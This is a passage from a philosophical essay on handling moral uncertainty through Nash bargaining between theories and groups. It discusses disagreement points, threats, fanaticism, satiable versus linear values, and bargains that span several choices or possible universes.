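Lloyd makes a different objection, that these defaults penalise risk-averse theories. In his banker case, the global health theory has a credence of 0.6 and the theory that favours future generations has 0.4. Let h be the percentage of the money that goes to health, and suppose the donation is worth √(h/100) on the health theory and 1 − h/100 on the other. The square root makes the health theory risk-averse, since half the money for certain is worth about 0.71, while an even chance of all or nothing is worth only 0.5.

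Under the random dictator point, the health theory has a 60 per cent chance of getting everything, so its disagreement value is 0.6. But 36 per cent of the money for certain has the same value, because √0.36 = 0.6. The health agent would therefore accept anything above 36 per cent, while the agent for future generations would give up anything below 60 per cent. The bargain falls between these figures, where h maximises

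0.6 × log(√(h/100) − 0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.6 − h/100)

The solution is h = 49.9. A theory with 60 per cent of the credence gets half the money.

With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the penalty is larger than Lloyd's discussion suggests. Both disagreement values are then 0, and the health theory's term becomes 0.6 × log √(h/100), which equals 0.3 × log(h/100). Its effective weight is therefore 0.3 against the other theory's 0.4, so it gets 3/7 of the money, or about 43 per cent. It keeps its 60 per cent only under the own-share rule, because no other division is better for both agents.

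Lloyd sees no reason why the banker's donations should depend on how each theory ranks gambles. Whether he is right depends partly on what the square root represents. If it means that each extra pound for global health does less good than the last, moving some of the money elsewhere is a sensible compromise, since the health theory still gets 71 per cent of its attainable value from half the money. But, as Lloyd points out, a function can rank gambles correctly without measuring how much good anything does, and the square root may only reflect caution about risk. The banker isn't gambling when she divides her money, so penalising caution seems arbitrary.

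It makes more sense as a prediction about bargaining between people, who can get nervous in a way that nothing inside the banker can. A negotiator who fears that the talks will collapse may well settle for less, and an opponent who notices this can exploit it.

### Defaults between groups

When groups bargain, what would happen without a deal is a fact about the world, though sometimes nobody knows it. Each group might keep using what it has, or they might fight. Lloyd mentions peace treaties as bargains that are clearly not market exchanges. Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that people who fail to agree may turn to voting or, in extreme cases, force.

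The table shows three possible defaults for two groups that value galaxies linearly and want to use them in incompatible ways. Group 1 holds 60 per cent of the galaxies and Group 2 holds 40 per cent. The figures are invented, and the bargaining weights are equal.

| What happens without a deal | Value to Groups 1 and 2 without a deal | Agreed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Each group uses its own holdings | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
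| War destroys half the galaxies, and Group 1 wins four fifths of the rest | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| Group 2 uses a quarter of its holdings to do harm worth 0.8 to Group 1 | −0.2 and 0.3 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

If the groups would use their galaxies separately without a deal, there is no surplus to share and no galaxies change hands. If they would go to war instead, the deal transfers 5 per cent of the galaxies to the stronger side, even though nobody fights. The groups have equal bargaining weights because their relative power already affects what each could secure without a deal. Weighting them by power as well would count it twice, just as credence is counted twice when it sets both the bargaining weights and the odds in the random dictator point.

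Real groups may also disagree about the default. If Group 1 expected to end a war with 70 per cent of the galaxies and Group 2 expected to end it with 40 per cent, no division could give both what they expected, and they might fight although both would regret it. Forethought points out that the distribution of power and the consequences of failing to agree can also change over time, so the date of a bargain can affect its outcome, and a group that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait.

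### Threats

In the last row of the table, Group 2 nearly doubles its share by being willing to do something that helps nobody. In Forethought's simple example of such a threat, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he hands over resources for purposes he thinks worthless. Unlike a moral trade, the threat is likely to leave the world worse by Bob's standards than if Alice had never been involved, whether he gives in or refuses.

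In the bargaining model, a threat is a change in the disagreement point. Suppose a party with weight p can commit itself to doing harm worth h to the other side if there is no deal, at a cost of c to itself. In the linear case, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1, its share changes by

p × h − (1 − p) × c

For Group 2, that is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, which raises its share from 0.4 to 0.75. With equal weights, a party gains from a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than it would hurt the party itself. A party with a weight of 1 per cent gains only if the harm to the other side would be more than 99 times the harm to itself. Even a party that small might gain from a threat, because Forethought thinks that some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than the good things that would make up for them.

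The other side also has to believe the threat. Once Bob has refused, mistreating the animals gains Alice nothing, so he may reasonably doubt that she would do it. But if superintelligent AI can make unbreakable contracts, it might also remove that doubt by letting an extortionist make an unbreakable commitment to carry out a threat.

Threats work only on people who care about what is threatened, so Alice's would not work on someone who is indifferent to animals. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. The Nash model leaves out the additional damage from threats that are carried out, because its parties always reach an agreement. If a galaxy used to carry out threats did 50 times as much harm as an ordinary galaxy did good, about 2 per cent of all galaxies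 would be enough to cancel out the value of the rest.

The worst-outcome rule is therefore dangerous between groups. Suppose a mediator used it to divide the galaxies between Alice's group, with a weight of 0.1, and Bob's, with a weight of 0.9. The worst outcome for Alice's group is to get no galaxies, which is worth 0. The worst for Bob's group is that Alice's group fills the galaxies with suffering animals, which is worth, say, −9 to Bob's group. Alice's share is then 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1, so her group gets everything. Her group doesn't have to threaten to do this harm, because being able to do it is enough under this rule. Every group would then have a reason to acquire the means to do whatever the others most feared.

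Abdullah's grant programme contains a harmless version of this, since having the hopeless rat experiment among the options shifts the choice to cash transfers, the favourite of the humans-only view. Nobody submitted the application to produce that effect. When one person weighs several moral theories, the options mostly come from that person's circumstances. Groups, unlike moral theories, can create a horrible option to frighten their rivals.

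Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy would help the mediator too. Filling galaxies with suffering is worse for Bob's group than letting Alice's group use them for something it values, and it is no better for Alice's group, so it is off the Pareto frontier and is excluded from the calculation. The worst remaining outcome for each side is to get no galaxies, and the calculation gives Alice's group 10 per cent. The own-share rule also excludes threats, as long as each party uses its share for what it values most and never to cause harm to gain leverage.

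The philosopher can stipulate either rule for moral theories. But between groups, the mediator's choice of baseline does not change what Alice would do if Bob refused to pay, so someone would have to stop her. Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. The groups best placed to make threats would have the most to lose by agreeing to such a system, and they could use those threats when negotiating over whether to adopt it.

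## Linear and satiable views: who gets the resources and who gets the value

Even when nobody makes threats, a bargain can leave a party with almost nothing it values, depending largely on how the parties value resources. Domination means that a party with a small weight decides the outcome or takes most of the resources. Swamping means that a party gets only a small fraction of its attainable value. Either can happen without the other. In the Milky Way deal, the utilitarians dominate because they take all but one of 20 billion galaxies, but they swamp nobody. When a large linear group and a tiny linear group divide the galaxies in proportion to power, nobody dominates, but the tiny group is swamped. Philosophers who worry about fanaticism have in mind the worst combination, where a theory with very little credence dominates and swamps the others.

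### The insect case

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate fanaticism with the example of Heiyau, who sympathises with the view that species makes no moral difference but is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, which is more than a billion for every human. She decides to devote almost all her time, money and energy to relieving insect suffering, even though she is almost sure that this does no good.

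MEC can support her decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that she has a credence of one in a million that insects are sentient, and that a sentient insect would matter a thousandth as much as a person. With 1.25 billion insects per person, the expected moral weight of all insects is 1.25 times that of all humans. But the size of the insect population matters to her decision only if her efforts can reach a large number of insects. If an hour of her time could help either ten people or a hundred insects, then under MEC she should help the people.

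Bargaining seems to avoid this problem. If her credence in a theory that favours insects is one in a million, and both sides value her time linearly, the Nash formula with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point gives that theory a millionth of her time, or about five minutes of an 80,000-hour career.

However, this works only if her doubt is moral. Whether insects can feel anything looks more like a question of fact, and the Nash model handles factual uncertainty within each theory, by taking expected values. If Heiyau is confident that species makes no difference and doubts only that insects are sentient, then she should already help insects according to the theory she is confident in, and no other theory has enough credence to change that. So her answer could be five minutes or most of a career, depending on how she classifies her doubt. The woman in MacAskill and colleagues' example,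 who wondered whether chickens were persons, could not tell which kind of doubt she had.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives a second example, from machine ethics. A firefighting robot has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home.

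| Option | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right under MEC because of a theory with 1 per cent of the credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is fanatical to the highest degree on their scale, and they propose replacing the average with a median. An option's median is the evaluation at the midpoint of the credence when the theories' evaluations are ordered from lowest to highest. Under this rule the robot goes left. But with only two theories, the median is always the evaluation of the one with more than half the credence, so the rule becomes "my favourite theory" and ignores the stakes.

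We sometimes want a theory's stakes to count even when our credence in it is small. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that someone who is almost certain of consequentialism might still be right to balk at killing one person for a slightly greater good, because she has a small credence that killing is seriously wrong. Few people would call her a fanatic, though her reasoning has the same structure as Heiyau's.

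### Whether fanaticism is avoidable

It may be impossible to avoid fanaticism without accepting something equally strange. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only a tenth of a per cent, so it seems timid to refuse. After 50,000 exchanges, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything, and he dies that night.

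Taking every deal is reckless, but anyone who stops has to say that no number of additional years could make up for a tiny loss of probability. The most natural reason is that the value of more years has a ceiling, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid views also have odd consequences. For example, which action is best may depend on events in remote regions of space and time that nobody here can influence. According to the online summary of Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism*, those who reject fanaticism face a similar choice. They must either let their ranking of two gambles depend on the scale of the prizes, or accept that at some point a minute change in probability outweighs any prize. On the other side, Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* regards the pursuit of tiny chances of enormous value as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory.

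Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a person who thinks recklessness is a mistake may still have to act recklessly. If she and the theories she takes seriously meet the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, she maximises a weighted sum of the theories' values, with a positive weight on each. If one theory sets no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit either, so she is reckless however small that theory's weight is. The argument doesn't rely on intertheoretic comparisons, so she can't avoid this result by scaling down the values that reckless theories assign.

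She can avoid the theorem's conclusion by rejecting one of its conditions, as "my favourite theory" does. The Nash rule also violates one, and as a result a series of its choices can be worse on every theory than some alternative series. The argument is therefore strong against people who accept MEC and hope to contain fanaticism by rescaling, but weaker against those who already accept this consequence of the Nash rule.

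The problem is acute for views that value galaxies linearly. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes both Forethought essays, MacAskill (2025) compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, even a utopia that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the attainable value, so the gamble is worth at least 180,000 times as much.

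Suppose someone has 1 per cent credence in that linear view and 99 per cent in a satiable view on which the utopia is as good as things can get. If the utopia counts as 1 unit on both views, MEC gives the gamble a score of at least 1,800 and the utopia a score of 1. MEC would therefore have her take the gamble, and humanity would almost certainly go extinct because of a view in which she has only 1 per cent credence. Under the Nash rule, with extinction as the disagreement point, she would take the gamble with a probability of about 1 per cent. That is far less fanatical, but still hard to accept when the alternative is a guaranteed utopia.

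### Dividing one resource

A small model shows when domination does harm. Two parties divide a single resource, the total is 1, and neither gets anything without a deal. The satiable party has a weight of 0.9 and needs only 0.01 of the resource. Its value rises steadily until it has that much and then stops. The linear party has a weight of 0.1 and always wants more. If x is the satiable party's share, the Nash solution maximises

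0.9 × log(min(100x, 1)) + 0.1 × log(1 − x)

Below x = 0.01, a larger share helps the satiable party far more than it harms the linear one. Above 0.01, a larger share still harms the linear party but no longer helps the satiable one, so the solution is x = 0.01. The linear party gets 99 per cent of the resource with a tenth of the weight, but the satiable party gets everything it wants. This holds as long as the satiable party's weight is above 0.01. If its weight were only 0.005, it would get half of what it needs.

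If both parties are linear and have incompatible aims, they instead split the resource by weight, as the theories did with James's charitable fund. A party with a weight of 0.001 then gets 0.1 per cent of its attainable value.

Many views probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a party values a share x at log(1 + x/10⁻⁶), so that each doubling of its share adds about the same amount of value once it has more than a few millionths. It always wants more, but a thousandth of the resource gives it half of its attainable value. Against a linear party with equal weight, its Nash share satisfies

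(x + 10⁻⁶) × log(1 + x/10⁻⁶) = 1 − x

In the solution, the logarithmic party takes about 8.1 per cent of the resource and gets 82 per cent of its attainable value. The linear party takes about 92 per cent of the resource and gets the same percentage of its attainable value.

The next table compares the fraction of attainable value each party gets under the Nash rule and under MEC with equalised ranges.

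| Parties and weights | Nash rule | MEC with equalised ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable (0.9) and linear (0.1) | 100% and 99% | 100% and 99% |
| Linear (0.999) and linear (0.001) | 99.9% and 0.1% | 100% and 0% |
| Logarithmic (0.5) and linear (0.5) | 82% and 92% | 81% and 93% |

The two methods differ mainly when both parties are linear, and even then the Nash rule gives the small party very little. So most of the protection for satiable views comes from putting the parties on equal scales rather than from bargaining. If the linear party's stakes counted a thousand times as much under MEC, the logarithmic party would get 31 per cent of its attainable value instead of 81. MacAskill raises the same question of scale about bounded and unbounded views. If someone has equal credence in both, it is unclear whether the unbounded view's vast ideal future should count for much more than the bounded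 view's modest one.

Satisfying a party can also take much more of the resource when its weight is large. If the logarithmic party's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its share of the resource grows from 8 to 41 per cent. The logarithmic party needs less and improves only slightly, from 82 to 94 per cent of its attainable value, while the linear party drops sharply, from 92 to 59.

### When each party starts with a share

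These results depend on the disagreement point. Suppose the logarithmic and linear parties each own half of the resource and keep it if there is no deal. The logarithmic party then has 95 per cent of its attainable value, and the linear party has 50 per cent. If the logarithmic party cut its share to 8 per cent of the total resource, it would lose 13 percentage points of value and the linear party would gain 42. But the linear party can offer only the same resource in return, so the logarithmic party refuses the deal, as it would if it had even a very slight desire for more. A party that had completely reached its limit would be indifferent to the surplus and would give it up for the smallest favour.

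The parties can trade only if their preferences differ in a second way. Forethought lists several possibilities: groups might want different kinds of star system, or one group might care more than another about resources close to home, be more impatient, or dislike risk more. They could also trade across possible universes.

Risk is a good example because some of it may be impossible to remove. Forethought suggests that even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a fifth of all resources are nearby and certain to be free. The rest are in one distant region, and there is an even chance that aliens occupy all of it. The logarithmic and linear parties each start with half of both. The linear party then trades its nearby resources, a tenth of the total, for distant resources that make up three tenths. This raises the linear party's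 expected value from 50 to 58 per cent of what it would expect if it had everything. The logarithmic party's rises from 94.7 to 95.4 per cent because its certain resources double, even though its nominal share of all resources falls from a half to 30 per cent.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that trades like this would move most resources to people with linear preferences. The example shows a shift in that direction, but only a modest one, because the logarithmic party still wants some of the distant region. The linear side gains far more in the Milky Way deal because the majority in that deal cares about little beyond its home galaxy.

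The timing of the bargain also matters. Many people have some wants that can be fully met and others that cannot. Suppose one party gets 90 per cent of its attainable value from the first hundredth of the resource and the other 10 per cent in proportion to its total share, and it bargains with a linear party of equal weight. If neither has anything to start with, the first party settles for a hundredth and the linear party takes the rest. But if the first party already has its hundredth and will keep it whatever happens, it has only its linear wants left to bargain for. The two then split the remainder equally, and the linear party's share falls from 99 to 49.5 per cent. Forethought makes the general point that, under Nash bargaining, people may be much easier to satisfy before they are rich than afterwards.

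People whose values are easy to satisfy are therefore in a good position. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote *Convergence and Compromise* with MacAskill, says in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that someone could reasonably expect a great future through trade if what they value requires little sacrifice from other groups. He says the same of people who only need their own part of the universe to be as they want it, provided the rest contains nothing they find morally repugnant.

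That condition may be hard to meet, because a view can be satiable about good things without being satiable about bad ones. MacAskill considers views that cap the total good and subtract the bad separately. On such a view, one star system might supply most of the good worth having, and one star system's worth of comparable bad could cancel it. In a civilisation that fills 10²² stars, that is only one part in 10²². People with this view would need very little territory of their own, but they would need a say in how everyone else used theirs.

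### Hybrid goods

Linear views that want the same resources can gain in one other way, by finding a hybrid good, such as the society that is both blissful and wise. Suppose there are two linear views. Spending all the resources on one view's ideal is worth 1 to that view and nothing to the other, while spending them all on the hybrid is worth h to each. If each side has half the resources, the hybrid helps both whenever h is above 0.5. If one side has 90 per cent, it would not agree to spend everything on a hybrid worth 0.8. But if half of all resources went to the hybrid and half to the larger side's ideal, the larger side would still get 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the smaller side would get 0.4 instead of 0.1. Good hybrids could therefore help minorities a lot, but the gains are limited. Two equal parties can at most double their value, and Forethought notes that a hundredfold gain would require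 a single good that is nearly optimal for a hundred value systems.

Forethought's doubts about hybrids between linear views rest on the idea that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. MacAskill cites a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could experience. The idea also doesn't determine how much value a particular compromise would lose. Bliss and wisdom, for example, might be easy to combine.

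Similar views may have the least to gain from trade when they agree about which resources matter but disagree about what to do with them. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences". In its example, Annie and Bob both think that spiritual worship matters but worship different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie can probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, since no single act of worship can serve both deities. But two groups that wanted almost the same kind of worship might find it easy to compromise.

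*Moral public goods are a big deal* proposes another route for linear views. Parties that disagree about what is best may still all value some other thing a little. In the essay's example, each of a million people owns a galaxy and can fill it with simulations of themselves or with flourishing lives that everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of flourishing lives at 1 unit and a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000, and does not care about anyone else's simulations. If everyone acts alone, each person gets 1,000 units of value from their own galaxy. If they all switch to flourishing lives, each person values all million galaxies, for a total of a million units, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

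Yet this may still count as swamping. Someone who could fill all million galaxies with their own simulations would get a billion units, so the deal raises each person from a millionth to a thousandth of their attainable value. A view on which only flourishing lives have value gains the most, going from none of its attainable value to all of it, even if hardly anyone holds it. The outcome would be just as lopsided if the shared good were worthless or cruel, so Forethought thinks that what the shared goods are may matter more than how much people care about them.

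Such a deal is also hard to enforce. A person who secretly kept their galaxy for simulations would gain 1,000 units and lose only one. A single refusal would stop a contract that required everyone to sign, and if 90 per cent were enough, each person could refuse and hope that enough others signed. Forethought currently prefers a government that taxes people and spends the money on goods they vote for, although this would force some people to pay for things they don't value. Theories inside one person do not have this enforcement problem, because a modeller can stipulate that they keep their agreements. Both halves of Jane were funding a shared good in this sense when they switched to bed nets.

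### How much the altruists would have

For linear views without a good hybrid or a shared good, the resources their holders control before bargaining starts matter most. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, meaning they want to promote what is good overall, then altruists may make up about ten in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind.

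The guess makes sense if all the altruists have linear preferences and about a tenth of people overall do. Suppose that one person in a thousand is an altruist and everyone is equally rich, so the altruists start with 0.1 per cent of the resources. If the nine tenths with satiable preferences sold nearly all their claims, and linear buyers got them in proportion to their wealth, the altruists would end up with about 1 per cent, ten times their starting share. Other linear groups would hold about 99 per cent.

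The factor of ten could be too high. Cosmic ambitions are rare today, and the people who have them are unusually likely to be altruistic. But in a very rich society, people may satisfy their ordinary wants and spend the rest on whatever they can't get enough of, which need not be moral. If half the population had linear preferences, the altruists' share would only double. Forethought points out that billionaires currently own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of what they would earn from a 5 per cent return. This suggests that great wealth doesn't reliably make people generous, though people who own galaxies may behave differently from today's billionaires.

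Even the altruists' 1 per cent may not go to a single view. Forethought argues that ethics has many "free parameters", choices that general principles leave open. Two utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, what wellbeing is, how different goods trade off, or the exact formula by which additional goods lose value. They might also disagree about how to reflect on these questions, such as how much to trust an intuition against a simpler theory. Suppose the altruists split into a hundred equal groups, each with its own precise view, and each group considers what the others build nearly worthless. Each group would then control 0.01 per cent of the resources and get about 0.01 per cent of the value attainable on its view.

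The same thing can happen inside one person. Dividing a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result of the Nash formula, but dividing it into versions with different ideals can. Suppose a person has 50 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over a thousand versions with incompatible ideals. Utilitarianism as a whole still directs half the resources, but each version directs only 0.05 per cent. If one of them is true, the person achieves 0.05 per cent of the value possible by that version's standard. Splintering hardly harms satiable views. If a thousand of them each needed a millionth of the resources, a thousandth of the total could fully satisfy them all.

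A small fraction of attainable value can still be an enormous amount of good. With 20 billion galaxies, each of the altruists' hundred views would get two million. Moorhouse warns in the discussion thread against thinking of such futures as barren, since a world with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value might still be far better than ours, and all the joy in it would be real. Swamping measures how far an outcome falls short of a view's ideal, and a linear view's ideal is extraordinarily high because it covers the whole reachable universe.

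## The scope of the bargain: single decisions, whole lives and possible universes

How much a party gets also depends on how many decisions the parties settle together. In a bargain over one decision, a theory's delegates have nothing else to trade. If the bargain covers several, they can concede decisions that matter little to them in exchange for getting their way on those that matter more. The bargain might cover a single donation or every choice in a life, or even what to do in universes that may not exist.

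### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On the utilitarian view, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and giving the money to extinction prevention is much better than giving it to homeless people. On the common-sense view, giving to homeless people is slightly better, and killing one is much worse than letting two die.

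The first number in each cell is the value on the utilitarian view, and the second is the value on the common-sense view.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to preventing extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Suppose Jenny treats the choices as two separate bargains, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point. The theories disagree about both choices, so the Nash solution to each is a fair coin flip. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on each theory. Jenny has a one in four chance of killing someone and giving the money to homeless people, in which case each theory loses the choice that matters most to it.

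If she bargains over both choices at once, she lets two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, a combination worth 9 on both theories. The worst value on the Pareto frontier is −10 for each theory, so each gains 19. Each of the two extreme options leaves one theory with no gain, so its Nash product is zero. The compromise still wins if her credences are unequal, as long as each is between 5 and 95 per cent.

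The wider bargain does better because it can reflect the stakes. In a single choice between two options, the only information the formula uses from each theory is which option it prefers. With two choices, the formula also uses how much each choice matters within each theory. The donation matters 19 times as much as the killing on the utilitarian view, and the reverse is true on the common-sense view. Jenny still doesn't need a common scale for the two theories, because each comparison is within one theory.

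Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a problem that her answer depends on how she groups her choices. The most fundamental description of her situation would include everything she will ever decide, but nobody can reason with that. A usable theory therefore has to give much the same advice when someone considers only part of their situation. No way of dividing a situation into parts is privileged, so the theory has to meet this condition for many different divisions. They call the condition small-world consistency, and the Nash approach violates it.

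MEC satisfies the condition in this case if Jenny has a fixed common scale. If the numbers in the table are on such a scale, she should let the two die because 19 is greater than 1, and fund the prevention of extinction for the same reason. She reaches the same answers whether she considers the choices separately or together. MEC loses this advantage if she rescales the theories for each choice, because it then permits even the worst combination.

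### One choice at a time or all at once

Newberry and Ord see a dilemma for the moral parliament. Voting on each decision separately can leave every theory worse off than deciding them together would, but settling everything at once would be too complex to offer much practical guidance. Even 20 yes-or-no choices can combine in more than a million ways. Considering only some of the decisions together reduces the losses from separate votes but doesn't eliminate them.

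The dilemma may be less severe in practice. Jenny can avoid the two coin flips without planning her whole life. She only has to notice that the stakes under each theory are much higher for one choice than for the other. Someone who kept a rough record of which theory's recommendations they had recently followed, and which decisions had the highest stakes under each theory, might get many of the gains. This would not guarantee consistency, and it would work badly if an important decision came as a surprise.

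Lloyd allows the theories' agents to make contracts about future choices. In one example, someone has equal credence in two theories and receives 100 units of a resource on each of two occasions. She can buy good D or E on the first occasion, and E or F on the second. A unit of D is worth 10 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and a unit of F is worth 1 on theory 1 and 10 on theory 2. A unit of E is worth 2 on both. If each agent spends half the resource on the available good that is worth most on its theory, the person buys 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, which is worth 750 on each theory. If the agents instead agree that both will buy D on the first occasion and F on the second, the total is 1,100 on each.

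The agents in this example know that they will face only these two choices. If they expected others, the contract would have to account for those too, which brings back the complexity that Newberry and Ord describe. Lloyd replies that a theory can be correct about what someone should do even if it is too complicated to use, and that people could follow a simpler rule that approximates it. He leaves finding that rule to future research.

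### Tom and Eve

A bargain can also cover facts that nobody knows yet. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, an online essay by Wei Dai, revisits the argument that total utilitarians should have agreed to give up influence in a universe like ours in return for influence in much larger ones. Perhaps they should now behave as if they had made that deal.

Dai first illustrated the argument in 2014 with Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Tom agrees to give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is the smaller kind, and Eve agrees to give him $100,000 if it is the larger kind.

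Tom bets ten times as much as Eve on an even chance, so the bet is a good one for her. It is also good for Tom, because he has so much more at stake in the larger universe that any extra money there is worth far more to him than his whole fortune in the smaller one.

Delegates in a moral parliament could make a similar deal. Those who care about the astronomical amount of good that a universe's resources could do would trade their votes in a small universe for extra votes in a large one. Dai took the smaller figure to be the best current estimate. So if someone's parliament had been active while the universe's size was uncertain, the delegates who care little about astronomical stakes would control it now. Dai still seemed to care about those stakes, and wondered whether to stop caring.

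### A bargain over two universes

In a small model of this reasoning, two parties have equal weights and get nothing without a deal. The universe is equally likely to have a size of 1 or a size of a million. The first party cares only about what fraction of the universe it gets, so all of the small universe is worth as much to it as all of the large one. The second party's utility is linear in the total amount it gets.

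Let s be the linear party's share of the small universe and t its share of the large one. Leaving out constant factors, the Nash solution maximises

(s + 1,000,000t) × (2 − s − t)

The first party loses the same amount by giving up 1 per cent of either universe, but 1 per cent of the large one is worth a million times as much to the linear party. The solution therefore has s = 0. The remaining expression is proportional to t(2 − t), which is highest at t = 1. The first party gets all of the small universe, and the linear party gets all of the large one.

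If the parties bargained separately in each universe, they would split both equally, and each would expect half of its attainable value. The wider deal raises the linear party's expectation to 99.9999 per cent and leaves the first party's at 50 per cent. The gains are more equal when each party would keep half of either universe without a deal. The linear party then trades its half of the small universe for another quarter of the large one, so it can expect 75 per cent of its attainable value and the first party can expect 62.5 per cent. Under either default, the linear party gets nothing if the universe is small.

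Suppose the large universe has only a one in a thousand chance of existing, and the parties again get nothing without a deal. With equal weights, the linear party still gives up all of the small universe for all of the large one. The trade roughly doubles its expected value, but leaves it with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting nothing. This reverses the usual pattern of fanaticism, because the enormous stakes make the linear party give up its influence in the universe that almost certainly exists. If the large universe were infinite, any chance of it might be enough for the linear party to make this trade, although expected values are then hard to compare.

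MEC gives the same result if each theory's range covers both universes. On that scale, the whole small universe is worth about a millionth of the linear theory's range and half of the other theory's. So someone using MEC could reach this outcome without imagining any deal.

A related online proposal replaces the size of the universe with a person's influence. Suppose that, before knowing how influential you will be, you are unsure whether to focus on your own conduct or on the total good you do. Everyone has the chance to lie or keep promises, so the least influential 75 per cent of people account for 75 per cent of what matters on the conduct theory, but they might account for only about 38 per cent of expected impact. A bargain between the theories could let the conduct theory guide you if you turn out to be in that group, and the total-good theory guide you if you end up in the top quarter.

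The figure of 38 per cent assumes that impact has a log-normal distribution, with a few people having far more than most. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 in the logarithm of impact. With a standard deviation of 2, the figure would be about 9 per cent, and ordinary people would matter even less to the theory concerned with total good. Either way, the deal would free the most powerful people from the rules that bind everyone else. This might well be objectionable under a theory about personal conduct, because many people think that a lie by a head of government is worse than the same lie by a private citizen. If so, that theory would require more in return for giving up its influence over leaders.

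### Whether an imaginary deal binds anyone

One reply to the Tom and Eve argument is that the parliament should not give away votes permanently while it is ignorant, and that any deal should depend on later discoveries. But Tom and Eve's deal already depends on them, since both prefer an arrangement that gives Eve more if the universe is small. Making the deal conditional therefore doesn't protect Tom in that case.

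Another objection is that nobody actually made the deal. Tom never signed anything, so he seems to have no reason to give up his money now that the universe appears to be small. One answer comes from updateless decision theory, which says people should follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned the facts. The theory is controversial, and *Beyond Astronomical Waste* grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument for various reasons. The essay also suggests that our universe might be a simulation inside a much larger one, which our decisions could affect. The delegates who sold their votes here would then still want a say in those decisions.

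Lloyd rejects this kind of backward-looking commitment for a different reason. In his theory, what someone should do depends on the contracts that the theories' agents would make, so it doesn't matter that no real contract exists. But he thinks those agents should use the evidence available now, because otherwise "the dead hand of her past evidence" would govern the decision-maker. If Tom and Eve had known that the universe was small, Tom would have had no reason to promise Eve anything.

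This undermines insurance, although it sounds reasonable. In Lloyd's own example, someone with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and a 20 per cent chance of another 100 later. Theory 1's agent worries about what theory 2's agent would buy with its half of the second 100 units, so it spends its own half of the first 100 units as theory 2 recommends. In return, theory 2's agent promises to spend 25.21 of its later 50 units as theory 1 recommends if the second 100 units arrive.

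Suppose the units do arrive. Lloyd concludes that the person should now act on the contract the agents would have made if they had known this from the start, in which theory 2's agent concedes only 5.04 units. But theory 1's agent has already given up everything the original contract required. It is as if an insurer, after a fire, paid only what it would have agreed to pay had it known the fire was coming. Before anyone knows whether the units will arrive, the expected value on theory 1 is 35.7 for the original contract, 0 for no contract, and about −33 for following Lloyd's rule throughout.

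Forbidding such trades altogether also has a drawback. In the model where each party keeps half of either universe without a deal, a ban would leave both with 50 per cent of their attainable value instead of 75 and 62.5. Before the size of the universe is known, that is worse by both theories' standards. Once it is known, a different deal would always have been better by the standards of one of them. Someone who thinks the trade should be judged from the earlier point of view should accept it even when it goes badly. If they think only present evidence counts, they have to accept that their policy was worse in advance by every theory's standards.

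### Changing one's mind about morality

A bargain that lasts a lifetime must also allow for changes in credence. Suppose theory 1's agent gives up some resources now in return for a favour next year, and by next year the person has lost most of her confidence in theory 1. Lloyd thinks the favour should shrink accordingly. On this view, the person imagines that she has always had her present credences and evidence, works out which contracts the theories' agents would have made over all her choices so far, and does what those contracts require now.

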